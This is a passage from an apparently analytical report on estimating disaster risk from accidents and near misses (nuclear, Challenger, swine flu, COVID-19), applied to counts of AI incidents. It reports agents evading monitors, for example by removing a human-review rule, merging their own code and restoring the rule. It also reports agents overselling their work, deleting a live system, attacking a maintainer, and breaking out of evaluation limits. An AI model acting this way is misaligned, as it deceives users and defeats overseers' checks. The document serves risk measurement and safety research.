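In the first week, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also overestimated the danger that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel would explode. Other experts then showed that the vessel contained too little oxygen for an explosion. About 140,000 people left the area. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the two million people around the plant received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. One research team later linked the accident to leukaemia and lung cancer, but a study of 32,135 people who lived within five miles found no consistent effect on deaths.

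The best precedent for the Three Mile Island accident came 18 months earlier, in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant designed by the same company, Babcock and Wilcox. Operators there also turned off emergency pumps by mistake, but the reactor was at 9% of full power, and after 22 minutes one of them noticed the open valve and closed a backup. NRC inspectors concluded that the incident had no implications for other plants. Safety experts at Babcock and Wilcox disagreed and drafted a warning to plant owners, but the company never sent it. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, kept raising the matter, and a commissioner asked for a report on March 29, 1979, the day after the Three Mile Island accident began.

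A government-sponsored study estimated in 1975 that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core meltdown each year. American plants had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by 1979, so on that estimate the chance of a meltdown by then was only about 2%. The meltdown at Three Mile Island that year supported critics of nuclear power, who had called such estimates too low. But some critics had also claimed that a meltdown would inevitably release large amounts of dangerous radiation, and this one didn't. Walker concludes that supporters had underestimated the risk of a major accident and critics had overstated its likely consequences. The accident was a reason to raise the estimated probability of a meltdown and lower its estimated severity, though researchers never determined how close the reactor vessel came to failing.

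### Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. The plant's managers first reported that the reactor was intact. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. It announced two deaths, while an American news agency, relying on a source in Kyiv, reported 2,000. In fact, 31 plant employees and emergency workers died soon afterward.

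Early estimates of eventual cancer deaths from the Chernobyl accident ranged from a few thousand to more than 100,000. In 2005 a group of UN agencies projected up to about 4,000 among the 600,000 most exposed people, and projections for all of Europe are higher. Nobody can check these figures by counting, because the extra cases are a tiny fraction of all cancers.

After the Chernobyl accident, doctors expected leukaemia to appear first, as it had among survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan. By 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) had found no increase in the hardest-hit populations, although later studies did find one among cleanup workers. But children were developing thyroid cancer, with about 1,800 cases in Belarus, Ukraine and Russia between 1990 and 1999. The bombs had exposed people mainly to a burst of radiation from outside the body, whereas Chernobyl put radioactive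 iodine into the milk that children drank.

Many Americans took Chernobyl as a warning about their own reactors, and in one poll 55% thought an equally severe accident was likely in the United States. Chernobyl was weak evidence of this, because American reactors had containment buildings and a design that ruled out the same kind of runaway reaction. Chernobyl released about 7 million curies of iodine-131, at least 350,000 times as much as Three Mile Island. A more relevant warning had come in 1983, when engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods could briefly increase a reactor's power. Chernobyl had the same flaw, but nobody made sure its operators understood the danger.

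### O-rings and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint against hot gas. The designers expected no damage to the rings, but on the second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them. The Air Force's Titan rocket, which used a similar joint and had a good record despite occasional erosion, reassured engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer. They also found in tests that a ring could still seal with more damage than they had seen, so the shuttle kept flying.

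Whenever one of the shuttle's O-rings came back damaged, engineers analysed it, judged the damage acceptable and approved the next flight. They took each successful flight as evidence that the damage was acceptable, and compared the next, slightly worse case with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), and found that the engineers had mostly followed the rules. A utility whose AI agent has opened forbidden files fifty times without causing harm could come to accept that behaviour in the same way.

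On January 27, 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any previous launch. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The next morning, *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

The engineers had struggled to prove that cold was dangerous because they looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, and some of those flights had launched in warm weather. Including the undamaged flights would have helped their case, because all four launches below 65°F had damaged the rings, compared with three of about twenty warmer launches. Statisticians who later analysed the full record estimated that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of catastrophic failure.

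NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The 24 safe flights before *Challenger* were too few to show which estimate was right. At a risk of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79%, so someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should still have given the engineers' estimate a 44% chance of being right. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all, and two ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68.

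### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught an influenza normally found in pigs. One died, about a dozen others were confirmed ill, and blood tests suggested that more than 200 had caught it. Most people under 50 had no immunity. Officials compared the virus with the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which had killed at least 20 million people. Few expected a pandemic that severe, but nobody could rule it out.

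They also thought a pandemic was nearly due. New strains in 1947, 1957 and 1968 suggested a cycle of about 11 years, which Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza researcher, had described in the New York Times that February. Dowdle (2006), in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, explains that the cycle was a mistake because the 1947 strain didn't differ enough from earlier ones to count. The recognised pandemics since 1890 had come 28, 39 and 11 years apart, an average of one every 26 years, which gives a base rate of about 4% a year.

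On March 10 the government's vaccine advisers met to discuss the outbreak. One argued that a pandemic had followed every new strain found before. But until surveillance improved, scientists mostly discovered new strains because they had caused pandemics, so the record left out most of the harmless ones. In 1918, for example, nobody would have noticed a strain that died out in a single barracks.

Most of the advisers later told interviewers that they had put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a number at the meeting. Three days later David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote to his superiors of a "strong possibility" and called the decision "go or no go". Manufacturers needed a quick answer about making the vaccine, but Sencer's plan also committed the government to using it. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would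 justify storing the vaccine instead, but never got an answer. The case against storing it was that a vaccine takes two weeks to work, while air travellers can spread influenza in days.

President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. By early April nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere else. In April and May, 15 experts put the chance of further outbreaks at 10% and thought an epidemic would be more like those of 1957 and 1968 than that of 1918. Vaccination began in October anyway. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) says the program vaccinated 45 million people in 10 weeks, though other accounts give slightly lower figures.

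The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme on December 16 after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and sometimes kill. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (Schonberger and colleagues, 1979) counted 532 patients who had fallen ill after a recent vaccination. Some would have developed the disorder anyway. The paper attributed just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations to the vaccine, or roughly 400 in all.

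That doesn't prove that 10% was too high, or that vaccination was foolish at that probability. Suppose a pandemic would kill 70,000 Americans and the programme would prevent a tenth of those deaths. At a 10% chance of a pandemic, the programme would save 700 lives on average. If one in twenty of the 400 Guillain-Barré cases was fatal, it would also cause about 20 deaths. On these rough figures, the programme would be expected to kill more people than it saved only if the probability of a pandemic fell below about 0.3%. By October, after eight months without further spread, the probability was probably well below 10%, but officials had never decided how low it would have to fall before they stopped.

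Sencer and Millar still argue that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake, though they concede that the decision to start vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate". Kilbourne, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, also defends his call for immediate vaccination.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

At the end of December 2019, health authorities in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of pneumonia cases, and scientists soon traced them to a relative of the SARS virus. SARS had infected about 8,000 people in 2003 and killed nearly 800 before health workers contained it by isolating the sick. That worked because patients were most infectious when visibly ill. The new virus also spread before symptoms appeared, but this was not yet clear in early January. On January 14, WHO repeated a preliminary Chinese finding that there was no clear evidence the new virus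 passed between people. China confirmed on January 20 that it did.

A better estimate was already available. By January 17 Thailand and Japan had found three infected travellers from Wuhan, while China had confirmed about 41 cases in the city. Epidemiologists at Imperial College London used the three cases abroad to estimate the total in Wuhan. The city's airport served about 19 million people, about 3,300 of whom flew abroad each day, and an infected person had about ten days to travel before being detected. The chance of finding any one case abroad was therefore about 33,000 in 19 million, or 1 in 575. Three cases abroad implied about 1,700 in Wuhan, with a plausible range of about 400 to 4,500.

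American health officials said that month the immediate risk to the public was low. They were right, but this did not mean it would stay low in the following months, because 100 infections that double every five days become more than 100,000 in fifty days. WHO later estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

Swine flu, another reassuring precedent, was a poor guide to the Wuhan virus, even though both viruses were new and passed between people. Investigators had looked for the swine flu virus outside the Fort Dix base for weeks and found nothing, whereas the Wuhan virus turned up in two other countries within three weeks of the first report.

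### The ozone hole

Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light, long before they found the hole over Antarctica. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Later forecasts were lower, and by 1984 the US National Research Council expected a loss of only 2–4% by late in the twenty-first century. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had already dropped by about a third. A NASA satellite had recorded similar values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

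The British team blamed CFCs for the ozone hole, while other scientists suggested air currents or the solar cycle. In September 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol, two weeks before researchers announced the first results of an aircraft expedition that strongly implicated the gases. The British team was right about the cause of the hole, which official forecasts had not predicted. Countries have since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. Estimates of the damage they avoided still come from models, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty.

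### When warning shots led to treaties

AI governance researchers recently compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 to learn when warning shots lead to international agreements. They found agreements more likely when five conditions already hold:

- An established institution has the expertise and standing to bring countries together.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
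- Governments have political reasons to cooperate.
- A workable solution is available.

After Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency could convene both Cold War blocs, and countries agreed on two treaties on nuclear emergencies within five months. Three Mile Island harmed nobody abroad and led to no treaty. Fukushima, which received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international nuclear event scale, led only to a non-binding plan. After COVID-19, countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which has no direct means of enforcement and doesn't include the United States.

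The comparison measures political response and doesn't test whether anyone judged the danger correctly. A strong response can follow a small danger, as when the United States set out to vaccinate its whole population against swine flu. O-ring erosion attracted almost no public attention before it killed seven people. The researchers call their findings a rough map rather than a predictive model. With so few cases, many other sets of conditions would also fit them.

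### Forgotten alarms and quiet successes

Six famous cases can show that a particular mistake happens and how people come to make it. They also disprove sweeping claims, such as that officials always play down accidents or that early fears are always exaggerated. But they can't show how often each mistake occurs. Even if the six were a random sample and four were underestimates, the true share of underestimates could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 96%.

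These accidents are not a random sample. If an operator at Three Mile Island had closed the valve after 22 minutes, few people outside the industry would have heard of that plant or of Davis-Besse. The record also tends to leave out false alarms that did little harm and dangers that an engineer noticed and fixed before anyone was hurt. A fairer sample might start with every case of a relief valve sticking open at a Babcock and Wilcox plant, whatever happened next.

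## What near misses and small incidents say about large ones

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that relief valves had stuck open nine times before at Babcock and Wilcox plants, without damaging a reactor core. An engineer who knew this in 1978 could have concluded that the plants could handle a stuck valve well, or that luck had prevented damage all nine times. There are now enough small AI incidents to count, and they can be interpreted in the same two ways.

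### Lucky escapes in experiments

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know the outcome was partly luck. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate medical decisions on a seven-point scale. In one case, a doctor performed heart surgery on a man, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The students read one version in which the man recovered and another in which he died. The doctor knew the same things in both, but the students rated the decision nearly a point lower when the patient died. That experiment had only 20 participants. In 2023, Aiyer and colleagues repeated it with about 700 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found the bias again, even among those who said outcomes shouldn't count.

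Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University added a near miss to this experimental design in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Business students, NASA staff and contractors read about a manager who was short of time, skipped a review and did not investigate a possible design flaw in a spacecraft. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused a fault, but the sun happened to be in a position that let the craft keep transmitting. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the mission failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the smooth mission, and lower after the failure.

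Near misses also affect what people do next. Dillon and Tinsley had participants operate a simulated Mars rover and decide whether to drive on when a dust storm was forecast, with a 40% chance that the storm would wreck the wheels. About three-quarters of those who had heard that the rover came through earlier storms drove on, compared with about one in eight of those who hadn't.

Some of that confidence may be reasonable. A rover with a 40% chance of failing in each storm would survive three storms only 22% of the time, so anyone who already doubted the 40% would have reason to doubt it more after the rover survived three. This reasoning doesn't apply to the spacecraft, because participants knew that only the position of the sun had saved it.

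How people read a near miss depends a lot on which details they hear. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin asked people how they would prepare for a hurricane. Those who read that their house had come through earlier storms undamaged took fewer precautions than people who knew nothing of its history. The effect went away when the story added that a tree had crushed a neighbour's car and would have hurt anyone inside. The house survived in both versions, but the crushed car made the story sound like a disaster that had almost happened.

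Something similar seems to happen in real organisations. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found that American airlines became safer after near misses with obvious signs of danger, but not after less alarming ones. Readers could therefore respond very differently to a report on the waterworks agent if it opens with the fact that the engineer happened to be in the building rather than the fact that no customer drank the water.

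### When a near miss should reassure

Both readings are partly right, because a near miss is evidence about two quantities. The yearly chance of a disaster is roughly the number of times a year that a dangerous sequence starts, multiplied by the chance that nothing stops it. A near miss shows that the sequence can start, which usually raises the estimate of how often it does. It can also show that a safeguard works, which lowers the estimated chance that nothing stops the sequence.

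Suppose the utility's manager expects an agent to interfere with the chlorine dose once in ten years, and has no idea whether the plant's separate controller would reject an unsafe command, so gives it an even chance. The estimated risk of an unsafe dose is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5% a year. Then an agent interferes in its first year of use, and the controller rejects the command. The manager now expects interference once in two years, and raises the chance that the controller will work from one-half to two-thirds (the usual correction after a single success). The estimated risk is now 0.5 × 0.33, or about 17% a year, which is more than triple the first estimate even though the controller worked.

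If a passing engineer had stopped the agent instead, the manager would have learned nothing about the controller and the estimate would be 25%.

A near miss lowers the overall estimate of risk mainly when people already know how often the danger arises. Coastal homeowners know roughly how often hurricanes come, so a house that survives several of them is probably sturdier than average. With a new kind of AI failure, hardly anyone knows how often the events that lead to it begin, and a near miss may be the first evidence that they begin at all.

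### What a clean record rules out

Analysts can use many harmless failures to put an upper limit on the chance that the next one is a catastrophe. If none of *n* failures was a catastrophe, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). After 1,500 failures without a catastrophe, the upper limit is 3/1,500, or 0.2% per failure.

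The limit is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, and the true rate may be far lower. But if AI systems fail in this way 1,500 times a year, a rate of 0.2% would mean three catastrophes a year, so a clean record of that length can't show that the danger is tolerable. The nine harmless cases of stuck valves ruled out very little, since they are compatible with a rate as high as 28%.

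The calculation also assumes that every case carries the same risk and that one case tells us nothing about the next. Neither assumption holds for records of AI failures. Developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may be able to do things its predecessors couldn't. If 1,400 of the 1,500 failures came from models that nobody uses any more, the clean record of the current models covers only 100 failures, and the limit for them is 3%. An analyst who counts each old failure as a tenth of a new one would have 240 cases and a limit of 1.25%, but would have to choose that fraction by judging how similar the old and new models are.

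Shared causes also reduce the effective size of the record. If 1,000 of the failures came from one bug in one product, they are closer to a single trial than to a thousand, and the limit rises to about 0.6%. Permissions matter too. If an agent that can only draft emails failed harmlessly 10,000 times, we would learn very little about the same agent with access to a chlorine pump.

### Heavy tails

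A different approach is to look at how quickly incidents become rarer as they get worse. In many kinds of disaster, including earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks, the sizes roughly follow a power law:

P(at least *x* deaths, given at least *x*₀) = (*x*/*x*₀)^(−α)

The exponent α measures how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Ten million deaths is a million times ten deaths, so with an exponent of 1, an event that kills at least ten people has a one in a million chance of killing at least ten million. With an exponent of 0.5, the chance is one in a thousand.

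Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard applied this method to terrorism in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (2013). They found an exponent of about 1.4 in data on about 13,000 deadly attacks since 1968, roughly 1,000 of which killed at least ten people. The September 11 attack on New York killed about 275 times as many people as a ten-death attack. By the formula, one in 2,600 attacks with at least ten deaths should be that large, so 1,000 such attacks had about a one in three chance of including one. Using several versions of the model, they put the chance between 11% and 35%. Given the record of smaller attacks, one this large was not very surprising, even though it struck most people as unlike anything before it.

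AI has had far fewer than 1,000 deadly incidents of any one kind, and the exponent is hard to estimate from a short list. Its standard error is about the estimate divided by the square root of the number of events. With 25 events and an estimate of 0.75, the plausible range runs from about 0.45 to 1.05. The chance that a ten-death incident becomes a ten-million-death incident could then be anywhere from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2 million. Even a perfect fit to small events might fail for large ones. Something may limit the damage, just as a waterworks can poison no more people than it serves. Or the largest events may come from a process that causes few of the small ones, as would happen if an AI system behaved well until it could take control.

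### Heinrich's ratio

Safety managers have long relied on a simpler rule. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. If that ratio were fixed, a company could estimate its risk of a major accident by counting minor ones, and lower that risk by preventing them.

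The safety consultant Fred Manuele looked into the ratio's origins in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Nobody could produce Heinrich's records, and later editions of his book described the basis for the ratio differently. It is also hard to see how Heinrich could have counted the 300 accidents that did no harm, since few companies recorded such accidents at the time.

A more serious problem is that minor and major accidents often have different causes. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker concluded that BP had taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. Wearing gloves and holding the handrail reduces injuries, but it doesn't stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) found that American airlines with more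 non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a lower passenger death rate, possibly because careful airlines report more incidents.

The idea behind the ratio is more defensible for accidents that share a mechanism. An agent that steals a password and does no damage may well be a small version of one that steals a password and poisons a town. But analysts would learn almost nothing about password theft from even a million legal citations invented by chatbots, because the mechanism is different. They therefore have to sort incidents by mechanism before counting them, which most public databases make difficult.

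### The nuclear precursor programme

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, learns from harmless events without assuming a fixed ratio. Since 1979 its Accident Sequence Precursor programme has estimated how likely individual events at American reactors were to end in core damage. Plant owners must report certain kinds of event whether or not anyone was harmed. For each important one, analysts take a model of the plant's safety systems, mark the parts that failed, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. An event with at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage counts as a precursor, and one with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as a significant precursor.

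In 2002, for example, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977, found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the pressure. It held, and nobody was hurt, but the analysts estimated that the event had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage.

The same arithmetic lets waterworks estimate the risk of a mass poisoning before one has happened. Suppose that after the agent raises the dose, a controller fails to block the command one time in ten, the staff miss the abnormal reading one time in five, and a tester downstream misses the chlorine one time in four. The chance that the overdosed water reaches customers is 1/10 × 1/5 × 1/4, or 0.5%. If utilities report ten such events a year, they should expect a mass poisoning about once in 20 years.

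In the programme's first results, Joseph Minarick and Charles Kukielka (1982) used events from 1969 to 1979 to estimate that American reactors suffered severe core damage at a rate between 1 in 600 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year. The government-sponsored study of 1975 had estimated 1 in 20,000. The nuclear industry's own safety institute thought the new figures were much too high. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, and even the lower rate would have led to about seven. Either the first estimates were too high or the plants became much safer after Three Mile Island, and probably both. The method is therefore better for ranking events and spotting trends than for predicting the number of disasters.

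### What an AI version would need

An AI precursor programme would first need rules requiring companies to report failures that did no harm. It would also need an agreed end point equivalent to core damage in a nuclear reactor, such as an AI system that its operators can no longer shut down. Analysts would then have to know how often each safeguard fails. Developers can measure some of these failure rates by planting attempts at sabotage and counting how many their monitors miss, but they would have to repeat the test for every new model.

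The hardest part of judging large incidents from small ones is that AI safeguards may fail together. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten for unrelated reasons, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If a model capable enough to evade one can also evade the others, the combined figure could be close to one in ten. Nuclear analysts have the same problem with floods and earthquakes, which can disable several pumps at once, but an AI model could also deliberately look for unguarded weaknesses.

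Nuclear engineers can also use physics to predict what happens to a core that loses its cooling. No one has a comparable account of how an agent's escape from a test environment would lead, step by step, to a civilizational hazard. The last few factors in the multiplication would be guesses, and they would determine most of the answer. A programme with a nearer end point, such as an agent gaining lasting control of a company's servers, could rely much more on measurement.

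### The Loss of Control Observatory

Nobody runs such a programme for AI yet, but researchers have begun to count failures in everyday use. The largest public count of agents defying their users comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X that mentioned AI and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded the irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post out of 9 for evidence of scheming, which the paper defines as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's developers or users did not intend.

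The researchers counted posts scoring 5 or more as incidents, even if they showed only disobedience or only concealment. After merging duplicates, they had 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, and one scored 8. In the incident that scored 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a widely used programming library.

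To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 of the posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, and their agreement with each other was 0.70. The scores are therefore about as consistent as human ones, but they don't measure danger. A post can score 5 because the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor, or there was some doubt about the post's credibility. Claude scored harm separately, and most of the harm was slight or easy to reverse, though one coding agent deleted a live system holding two and a half years of student submissions. Extrapolating from the steep drop between 5 and 8 to the chance of a 9 would also be a mistake, because the scores are labels and the steps between them have no fixed size.

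The count rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts discussing scheming rose by a factor of 1.7 and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3, so the increase is unlikely to be just people complaining more about AI. The comparison can't show whether the agents behaved differently or people used them more. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, along with better reporting. The count is the amount of use multiplied by the failures per use and by the share of failures that somebody posts with good evidence. If the use of agents tripled in those months and people became 1.6 times as likely to post a good screenshot, the count would have risen almost fivefold with no change in the agents.

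### The record of July 2026

In August 2026, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that the Observatory had counted more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. A Chinese news report, Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gave the exact figures, 306 in July and 158 in June.

The doubling looks less dramatic next to the earlier data. The researchers counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to March 12 and 306 in July, about 10 a day in both periods, so most of the rise from June was a return to the spring level. The record was 338 incidents in the 30 days to August 7, or 11.3 a day, compared with the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. If both are 30-day averages, the March peak was about 315 incidents, and chance could easily produce the difference. People probably used agents more in the summer than in the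 spring, so the number of posted failures per use may even have fallen. But users may also have grown so used to disobedient agents that they stopped posting about them, much as engineers got used to damaged O-rings before *Challenger*.

The total is almost certainly too low. According to Eastern Eye, most of this year's cases came from software developers who posted about their own work, and the Observatory thinks it is undercounting. A failure enters the data only if someone notices it and posts about it on X. The count is least reliable for the behaviour that would matter most, because an agent that hides its actions well won't appear in the data at all.

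Other counts differ widely because they cover different things. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of all kinds between May and July, about half the number the Observatory found in July alone. The OECD's news monitor puts the Observatory's 300 cases in a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), because one news story covered them all. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases and warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a September Axios story about OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers examining tens of thousands of episodes. Comparing a January figure from one of these sources with a September figure from another could show a rise or a fall, depending on which sources were chosen.

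### Failures per session

To learn whether agents are behaving worse, researchers need to know how often they behave well. The AI research group Transluce therefore started with ordinary work sessions instead of complaints. It used language models to search 8,600 coding-agent sessions, from a public dataset and its own staff's work, for two behaviours. One was overselling, in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. The other was monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens or skips a check on its work without permission.

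Transluce called a case severe if the behaviour was blatant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent removed the rule requiring human review, merged its own code, and then restored the rule. In the public dataset, 1.9% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% contained severe overselling. Transluce used a second model to generate arguments against each severe verdict, which should have removed many false alarms.

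These rates are more informative than a raw count, but they don't describe agents in general. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user wrote unusually strict review rules for the agents to break. Without those cases, the rate would be about 1%. Many sessions had no review to evade, so the rate among sessions where evasion was possible must be higher than 1.9%. Different models also did different tasks, so the data can't show which model behaves best or whether newer models behave better than older ones.

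Even so, the study suggests how much the public counts miss. If developers ran a million such sessions a day (an invented figure), a 2% rate would produce 20,000 severe cases a day, while the Observatory finds about ten cases of all kinds. Some of the 20,000 would involve code that went live without a colleague reviewing it.

More serious failures appear to be much rarer. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, discusses cases in which models broke out of their limits and acted against real systems. It cites a search of 141,006 of Anthropic's evaluation runs that found three incidents. That is about 1 in 47,000, though with only three cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. The rate in normal use could be lower, because evaluations often push models harder than customers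 do. It could also be higher, if the search missed cases or the models behaved better because they recognised a test.

### Failures per mile

Driverless cars are the only kind of AI with a good public record of both failures and use. California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the number of miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to check how well news-based incident data tracks actual incidents.

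The monthly number of incidents in the AI Incident Database correlated at only 0.12 with the monthly number of reported collisions. When the researchers sorted each month into phases like those of an epidemic, such as "rapid expansion", the two sources agreed on the phase barely more often than they would by chance. After Cruise suspended its cars in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero, but the database's count, which is based on news reports, went up because journalists were writing about the suspension.

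From December 2020 to November 2024, the database had 39 incidents for 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 per million miles, though some of those incidents happened outside the state. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat over that period while the rate per mile fell, which suggests that more driving, rather than worse driving, kept the number from falling. However, the decline in the rate was small enough to be due to chance.

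The study also rated 72 of its 75 driverless-car incidents, or 96%, as negligible or minor. That rating comes from a database field about impact on national security, so the 96% shouldn't be used in any argument about how dangerous driverless cars are. None of the 75 counted as severe, although they include the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Allegations that Tesla had exaggerated what its software could do received a higher rating than that death. Abraham and colleagues point out the flaw and recommend the scales that crash investigators use. Scales built for AI, such as the one in MIT's incident tracker, at least rate harm directly.

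When there is no direct record of how much people use a piece of software, researchers have to estimate it. Abraham and colleagues estimated the use of deepfake tools from the number of people who had bookmarked them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After this adjustment, the risk from deepfakes appeared to jump in March 2022, a year before the raw count rose sharply. They linked the jump to the release of two popular face-swapping programs, but both programs came out in 2023. A poor measure of use can produce a jump like this even when the risk hasn't changed.

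A good measure makes it possible to compare Waymo's safety record with that of human drivers. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), Fortune reported the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough, and the distance is long enough, that chance can't explain a gap of that size. The evidence on deaths is weaker because deaths are rare. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at that rate we would expect about three over the same distance, too few for a precise comparison.

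The miles are even weaker evidence about the risk of a failure of the whole fleet. Waymo's cars share their software, so a bad update could affect thousands of them in the same hour. The relevant trials for that danger are software updates. If the company had released 60 updates without a fleet-wide failure, the chance of one with the next update could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three.

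## Scales and laws that measure harm done

Researchers need a scale of harm to compare a fatal crash with a leaked medical file or a fraud. The scale in MIT's AI Incident Tracker grew out of *Adding structure to AI Harm*, a 2023 framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET separated tangible harm, such as injuries and financial losses, from intangible harm, such as privacy violations. People can observe tangible harm directly, so they record it more consistently.

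An earlier CSET severity scale, which the AI Incident Database still hosts, counted near misses as well as actual harm. On that scale, a "severe" incident could be one that killed a small number of people or almost did, so nobody could tell from the rating alone whether anyone had died. The MIT scale is meant to rate the harm an incident did.

### Thirteen categories and five levels

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker rates each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in 13 categories. Ten of them follow CSET's framework: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to find out what is true) and child sexual exploitation. In each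 category, a score of 1 can mean either trivial harm or no reported harm. The scale applies to single incidents, so it leaves out harms that build up across many of them, such as job losses.

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the university, has published a ten-category version with thresholds. Four of its categories show how different the units are:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
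|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No breach, or a contained leak of basic data | No effect, or minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
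| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people | Authoritarian takeover |
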